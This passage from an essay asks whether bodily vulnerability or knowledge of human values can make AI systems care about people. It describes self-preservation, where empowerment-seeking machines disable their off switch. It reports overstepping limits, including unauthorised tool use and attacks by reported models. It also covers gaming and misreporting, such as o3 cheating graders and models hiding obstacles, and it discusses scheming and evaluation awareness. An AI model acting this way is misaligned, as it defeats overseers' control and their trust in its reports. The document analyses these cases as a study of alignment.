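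So a designer can't make an agent caring by setting a single weight. A weight that makes it generous when food is plentiful might not do so when food is scarce, which is when its partner most needs help. Human families can also become less generous when resources are short, but people who buy a robot to look after their mother would probably want to know in advance whether it will still look after her during a power cut.

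### Could mortality lead to care?

Christov-Moore and colleagues think care could develop without a designer adding a term for it. They define an embodied agent as one that its surroundings can alter, and therefore damage. They add that it is mortal, meaning it can enter states from which it can't act or recover. They don't count "death" in most simulations as mortality, because it only starts a new episode.

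A mortal agent in an unpredictable world can't know which resources it will need later. They argue that it should therefore try to keep its options open, a drive that researchers call empowerment. The standard definition is

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is what the agent does, *S*′ is the state of the world afterwards, and *I* measures how much the first determines the second. The agent's empowerment is the highest value it could reach by varying its actions. If chance plays no part, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes it can bring about. A robot that can reach any of four rooms has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. One shut in a cupboard, where nothing it does makes any difference, has none, and neither does a dead one.

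The argument from empowerment to care has two parts. First, other agents affect which futures remain possible. A robot on a space mission has more options if the crew is healthy and able to repair it, so it benefits from protecting them. Second, a vulnerable agent is supposed to distinguish less sharply between itself and others. It has imperfect control over its own body, so it can't define itself as whatever it controls. Its model of itself might come to include anything that reliably coordinates with it, including other agents, which it would then look after as it does its own limbs.

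Christov-Moore and colleagues define mortality, vulnerability and related terms in the language of reinforcement learning, and suggest ways to simulate them. They don't derive the softening of the self mathematically, and they report no experiments of their own. The main evidence they cite for care is Yoshida and Man's experiment, which supports the claim that coupling produces care better than it supports Christov-Moore and colleagues' account of how coupling arises. Agents that could see each other's needs and faced a common risk still didn't help until the researchers added a coupling term. Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly reply that the experiment didn't test their full proposal, because those agents weren't trying to keep their options open and lost nothing by dying.

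They also cite a simulation in which an agent sought as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. It had no explicit goal of helping a pet, but it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move about more. It did this when the researchers included the pet's states among those it represented, presumably because the pet's movements then counted towards the variety it was seeking. If so, the researchers had again decided whose life mattered to the agent.

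Later work hasn't settled the question. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes a simulated agent that can't be reset after it dies, which is close to the kind of mortality Christov-Moore and colleagues had in mind. The agent learns to use language through encounters that affect its survival. The study examines what the agent learns to say to survive, not whether it cares about the listener. It covers one configuration and a few scripted partners, and the agent's simulated body can only deteriorate.

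### Keeping options open, including other people's

The philosophical case for empowerment has a similar gap. Guckelsberger and Salge argue in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that the drive to maximise empowerment gives a precarious agent values of its own, which make features of its surroundings relevant to it. This would answer the enactivists' complaint that a robot's goals belong to its designer. But those features are relevant to the agent's own identity, and a child's drawing that matters to a parent contributes very little to a robot's identity.

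Christov-Moore and colleagues expect a mortal agent to be cautious about anything it can't undo, and they regard this as a safeguard. Such caution would be useful in a machine with access to a power station. At the dinner table, however, throwing away the drawing and throwing away a dirty napkin are both irreversible, and each leaves the robot with one less object it could move later. A robot that wanted only to preserve its options might keep the drawing and all the napkins for the same reason.

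A robot can also increase its empowerment by controlling people. A robot that can only switch a lamp on or off can bring about two outcomes, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If it can also lock the front door, it can bring about four, or 2 bits, and whether a teenager goes out now depends on the robot. Christov-Moore and colleagues anticipate this problem and reply that agents who restrict others to gain short-term options often harm themselves in the long run, because cooperation makes more futures available to everyone.

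This is persuasive where the parties need each other, as on the space mission. It is much less persuasive in eldercare, the first setting the paper lists where machines will have to provide care. A bedridden woman with dementia can't repair the robot or find it new resources, and she may not coordinate with it reliably enough to become part of its model of itself. The robot would have more options if it left her alone. People often care most for those least able to help them, and the drive to keep options open doesn't explain why a machine would do the same.

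Like Cannon's human-like machine, a mortal one might also resist being switched off. The definition of mortality makes this worse because it depends on the agent's own point of view. Christov-Moore and colleagues would count being switched off as terminal if the machine could not restart itself, even if engineers could. Its empowerment would fall to zero, so the drive that is supposed to make it considerate would also give it a reason to disable the switch.

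They acknowledge this risk and offer two replies. The first is that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than one that wants to persist. The second is that vulnerable machines may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. The first reply compares two dangers without showing that either is small. The second assumes that a shared need for survival brings agreement, but it wouldn't for the two cells with too little sugar.

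They also claim a subtler advantage, that people would find such a machine easier to understand. This seems right, since most of us can predict what a frightened or hungry animal will do far better than what an unfamiliar optimisation program will do. But understanding the machine would not by itself make it safe, just as people who understand why a starving dog guards its bowl still keep their children away from it.

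## Does knowing what people care about make a machine act on it?

A machine could know exactly what people want and still be a danger to them, because knowing what another creature wants doesn't always lead to helping it. People keep their children away from a starving dog, for example, because they know it wants food. Language models already predict quite well what most people find good, bad or upsetting, so it matters whether this knowledge is enough to make a machine act on it or whether something more is needed.

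### Beliefs and desires

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Two people may both believe that it is raining, but only the one who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. Philosophers who agree with Hume often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. The belief that it is raining should change if it turns out to be dry outside, while the desire to stay dry gives someone who is getting wet a reason to change their situation, for instance by standing in a doorway. A home robot's prediction that the parents would miss their child's drawing works like a belief, because the robot should revise it if they turn out not to mind. On the Humean view, the prediction will affect the gripper only if something in the robot also works like a desire to spare them the loss.

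On the Humean view, knowledge still affects much of what people do. A father who learns that whole grapes can choke a toddler starts cutting them up because he already wants his child to be safe. The view also allows desires to change, and it doesn't imply that having them requires a body. But if it is right, learning more about people wouldn't by itself make an indifferent machine care about them.

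*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a related claim about AI, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these and still have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its final goal. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

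The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still plan well, for example by scheduling all his dental appointments on Tuesdays.

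Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that any particular machine is likely to have bad goals. He adds in a footnote that it also doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal would be easy. He thinks people could often predict a machine's goals, for example from what its designers were trying to build, if they were competent.

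If Bostrom is right, the thesis also counts against the strongest claim for embodiment, because it would allow for a bodiless machine whose final goal is to look after people. Enactivists would object that such a machine has no goals of its own, only its designer's. Bostrom doesn't try to refute this, but he is mainly interested in what machines will do, and a system that reliably steers towards an outcome will tend to bring it about, whoever the goal belongs to.

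### Can anyone understand a value and not care?

Some philosophers deny that understanding and motivation can be separated so easily. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. John McDowell defended a related view in the 1970s. In his account, a kind person who notices that a friend is upset sees the distress as a reason to do something, not as a neutral fact to be combined with a separate wish to help. A person who isn't moved at all hasn't seen the situation in the same way.

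Everyday judgements give this view some support. If a man says that cruelty to animals is terribly wrong but kicks his dog every morning without reluctance, most people will doubt that he means it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compared people who are never moved by their moral words to someone blind from birth who uses a device to apply colour words, and always does so correctly. We may hesitate to say that this person has fully mastered the word "red". Smith thought that someone might similarly use moral words correctly without fully mastering them, if those words never moved them.

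Depression is a problem for the view that moral judgements always motivate. A severely depressed person can remain convinced that they ought to call their lonely mother, yet feel no motivation to do it. Smith and others therefore claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are practically rational. Bostrom can accept this weaker claim because his machine only has to be good at prediction and planning, and he allows that it might lack some other faculty that full rationality requires.

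People with psychopathy seem to offer a more direct test. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, lack of guilt and antisocial behaviour. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopaths and ten other patients in English high-security hospitals could tell moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Young children can do this. Most people say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would not. The psychopaths drew much less of a distinction, and they mentioned harm to the victim less often when explaining their answers.

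They made the opposite mistake to the one Blair had expected. They treated talking in class, like hitting, as wrong even if no rule forbade it. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules because they hoped to be released. If so, the task measured how they wanted to appear as well as what they knew.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove this incentive in 2012. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were ones people consider wrong even when no rule forbids them, then asked which ones, so prisoners could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well they did, although some components of the score did, as did intelligence. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

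A Humean will say that these prisoners knew what was wrong and didn't care. McDowell could reply that they knew only what other people *call* wrong, which is what the forced-choice task tested. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, but engineers working on value learning may not need it to. A machine that accurately predicts people's moral judgements has shown the same kind of knowledge as the prisoners. If full understanding requires more, engineers can't infer it from accurate predictions and will have to watch what the machine does.

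The prisoners also had bodies that could go hungry and feel pain, so having a human body with needs isn't enough to produce concern for others. Someone who thinks bodies matter could reply that psychopaths tend to react less, physically, to other people's distress. Blair reported in 1997 that psychopathic prisoners' skin responded less than other prisoners' to pictures of people in distress. On that view, psychopaths would resemble the uncoupled agents in the food-sharing simulations, which had needs and could observe a partner's hunger but let the partner starve.

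### The genie and the burning building

Similar issues came up in an argument about language models that began in 2023. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed earlier warnings from Soares and his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a person asks a genie for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Soares used the example of Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

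GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, didn't behave like the genie or the broom. It usually did what people meant. Barnett argued that this was evidence that part of the alignment problem was easier than the institute had suggested. To identify that part, he distinguished three things a machine might do:

- It might understand human values somewhere inside, though it could still lie about them or stay silent.
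- It might give people a usable judgement of how good or bad any outcome is. Barnett called producing such a judgement the value identification problem.
- It might care about bringing good outcomes about.

He thought GPT-4 was close to solving the value identification problem about as well as an ordinary person could, but he wrote, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value." His complaint was that the institute had described both identifying human values and caring about them as hard, and that only caring still looked hard. He did not claim that the institute had expected AI to misunderstand people.

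Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He said the difficulty was always in shaping its preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes matters because designers have to get all of it into those preferences when they can't reliably instill even a simple goal. Barnett replied that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

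Both are partly right about the history. Barnett quotes Soares as warning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", which sounds like the identification problem. But Soares's example of people using contraceptives was about motivation, so he seems to have thought both problems were hard.

If a language model can judge outcomes, a designer might be able to build a machine with the instructions "ask the language model what's good and do that", which are short however complicated human values are. A sceptical commenter replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a language model inside the machine would be far more useful than a stranger on the phone, because it would have the machine's information about the decision and could keep up with its reasoning.

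That is a fair answer, but the machine would also search for plans the language model approves, and a wide search tends to find plans the model approves by mistake. Suppose the home robot generates 1,000 ways of clearing the table, of which 5 are acceptable to the family. The language model approves all 5 and rejects 99% of the others. It wrongly approves about 10 of the 995 bad plans, so two thirds of the approved plans are bad. A model that is right 99% of the time may be good enough to answer a parent's questions and still be a poor guide for a robot that searches widely. Searching for the highest-rated plan could be worse, if the model overrates unusual plans the most.

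### Does reality bite back?

Another reply to Barnett gives a reason to expect understanding to come more easily than caring. False beliefs lead a system to make errors, which training can correct. A reasoning flaw that causes errors in chemistry will probably cause them in economics too, so training on almost any difficult task tends to correct it. But a machine can predict eclipses equally well whether or not it values human welfare, so training it to predict them won't make it care about people.

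A commenter objected that developers choose what training rewards. If half the examples test whether the model behaves well, training will penalize bad preferences as much as false beliefs. For instance, a model that learned never to lie would score worse on examples where lying protects someone from a murderer, and would learn the exception.

The reply was that training responds to behaviour, and a system can behave well for the wrong reasons. Suppose a system's real goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and it believes that pleasing its trainers now will help it do so later. It will score as well as a system that shares the trainers' goal. This example is hypothetical, not a finding about GPT-4. One commenter asked what evidence could show that a language model predicts human preferences without having any itself. Another accepted that language models already care about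 people's preferences. He thought the open question was whether they would still do so in unfamiliar situations and when pursuing a goal much more intensely.

Yudkowsky has since added a note to the genie story denying that it was a parable about AI, which some readers found hard to believe. Barnett wrote a year later that he had worded his post carelessly but stood by its content. He restated his main point in terms of behaviour, saying that many people around 2015 had feared a general AI would pursue a badly worded goal to its logical extreme, and that language models typically don't. One reviewer of the post agreed that people had changed their minds about how hard it would be to extract approximate human values, and suggested that they had forgotten doing so.

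### A model that went ahead anyway

Since then, language models have become agents that can work on long tasks with little supervision, which gives them more chances to act against people's wishes. On 28 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model showed more deception than its predecessor in internal tests, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

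In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but overstepped its scope more.

These reports don't show that the model knew what users wanted when it overstepped, since it may sometimes have misjudged how much permission it had. An older model, OpenAI's o3, is a stronger example of a model knowing what users want and not doing it. The evaluation organisation METR reported in 2025 that o3 often cheated on programming tasks. In one, it was supposed to make a program faster but instead wrote code that found the answer the grading software had already calculated. When METR asked about such solutions, o3 said they weren't what the user intended.

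Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. A more capable model presumably understands instructions at least as well, so this suggests that better understanding doesn't guarantee more restraint. But an attack also takes skill, and the earlier models may have tried and failed.

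OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model's results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to report on its work without mentioning known obstacles, which its user would want to hear about.

### Changing what a model does

Developers can train a machine to act on what it knows without giving it a body. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read a short set of written principles against deception and reason about them before acting. In tests across a wide range of situations where a model could secretly break a rule or withhold information, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

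Before this training, o3 probably already knew that people dislike being deceived. The training probably made it use that knowledge when choosing what to do. The home robot likewise needs to use what it knows when it plans how to clear the table. However, after training, the models wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is checking.

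Training can also change a model's conduct in ways its developers don't intend. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. Afterwards, the model gave alarming answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. This hardly happened when the researchers kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. The difference seems to come from what the examples implied about the assistant's attitude to the user.

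If a motivation is whatever consistently determines which of the available actions a system takes, these experiments are good evidence that training can shape motivations in a system without a body. They don't show that the models feel anything, and Masi would say that nothing matters to the models. A Humean can leave open whether they feel anything, because the kind of desire needed for action is a state that makes a system change the world to fit it.

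Defenders of embodiment have a better reply, which is about how long such motivations last. Most parents keep looking after a baby after weeks of poor sleep, even when nobody is watching or they would much rather be elsewhere. That concern evolved under a great many conditions, whereas training from human feedback, which may also help to ground a model's words, covers far fewer. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent but worse at respecting limits, which suggests how delicate the outcome of training can be. But defenders would still need to show that having a body makes parental care durable. Its evolutionary history might explain this instead, and engineers could try to imitate that history with more varied training.

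### Whose wishes, and which ones?

Suppose a home robot always acts on what it knows about people's wishes. Many parents throw away most of their children's drawings after bedtime. A robot that watched such a family for a year would learn to do the same, and perhaps to push the drawings to the bottom of the bin, where the child won't see them. It would be doing what the parents want, but the child would be furious.

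Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no amount of observation can settle what a machine should do in such cases. They rely on a modest version of what the philosopher G. E. Moore called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deriving what ought to be from what is. They put it as a condition on arguments with premises *p* and a conclusion *c*:

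*N*(*c*) ∧ *G*(*c*) → *N*(*p*).

If premises fully support a conclusion about what someone ought to do, at least one of them must already be normative, meaning that it guides action or evaluates something. The fact that these parents throw away most drawings therefore doesn't by itself imply that the robot ought to throw away this one.

The obvious missing premise is that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that adding it makes the argument valid, but they think the premise is bad. Most people cheat a little, and they don't want machines to copy that. Nor do people want to have all the values they see in one another. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and was soon producing racist abuse. A robot wheelchair did much better by learning to keep right from considerate pedestrians, but Kim and colleagues point out that its developers had chosen whom it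 watched, and that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York pavement.

They call this kind of copying mimetic alignment. They prefer "anchored" alignment, which ties a machine's behaviour to values worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. One of their anchors is a test of whether a person's reasons would still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted on them. A thief who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same.

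The parents might pass the same test. Their reasons are that the house is filling up with paper and the child won't notice, and these seem to hold even though many other parents act on them. Kim and colleagues' two further principles, respect for autonomy and maximising welfare, might count against the secrecy. But somebody still has to decide which principles to use and how to describe the parents' reasons. Anchoring is an improvement because it makes the normative premise explicit, but people can still disagree about what the premise should be.

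Majority preferences can also be unjust. Kim and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania convention that voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote. A system that had learned the delegates' preferences perfectly would have learned an injustice. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider arguments that challenge human values by pointing to their evolutionary origins. If people favour their own relatives and groups because this once helped their ancestors to reproduce, that explains the preference without showing that a machine should act on it. The same doubt applies to any values that a machine might gain from a faithful copy of a human body.

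The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. He thought they shouldn't try to find the one true morality and build it into machines, because people reasonably disagree about what it is. He considered several ways of finding shared principles, including looking for values that most cultures already hold, such as human rights, and asking what people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in society. His proposal is itself normative, since it assumes that fairness to people who disagree is important, but many of those people could accept it.

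Gabriel also pointed out that "what people want" can mean what they say, what they intend, what their choices reveal, what they would want if better informed, or what is good for them. These can differ even for one person. A mother who told the robot to clear everything away may be glad in twenty years that it kept a drawing, or may regret that it kept hundreds.
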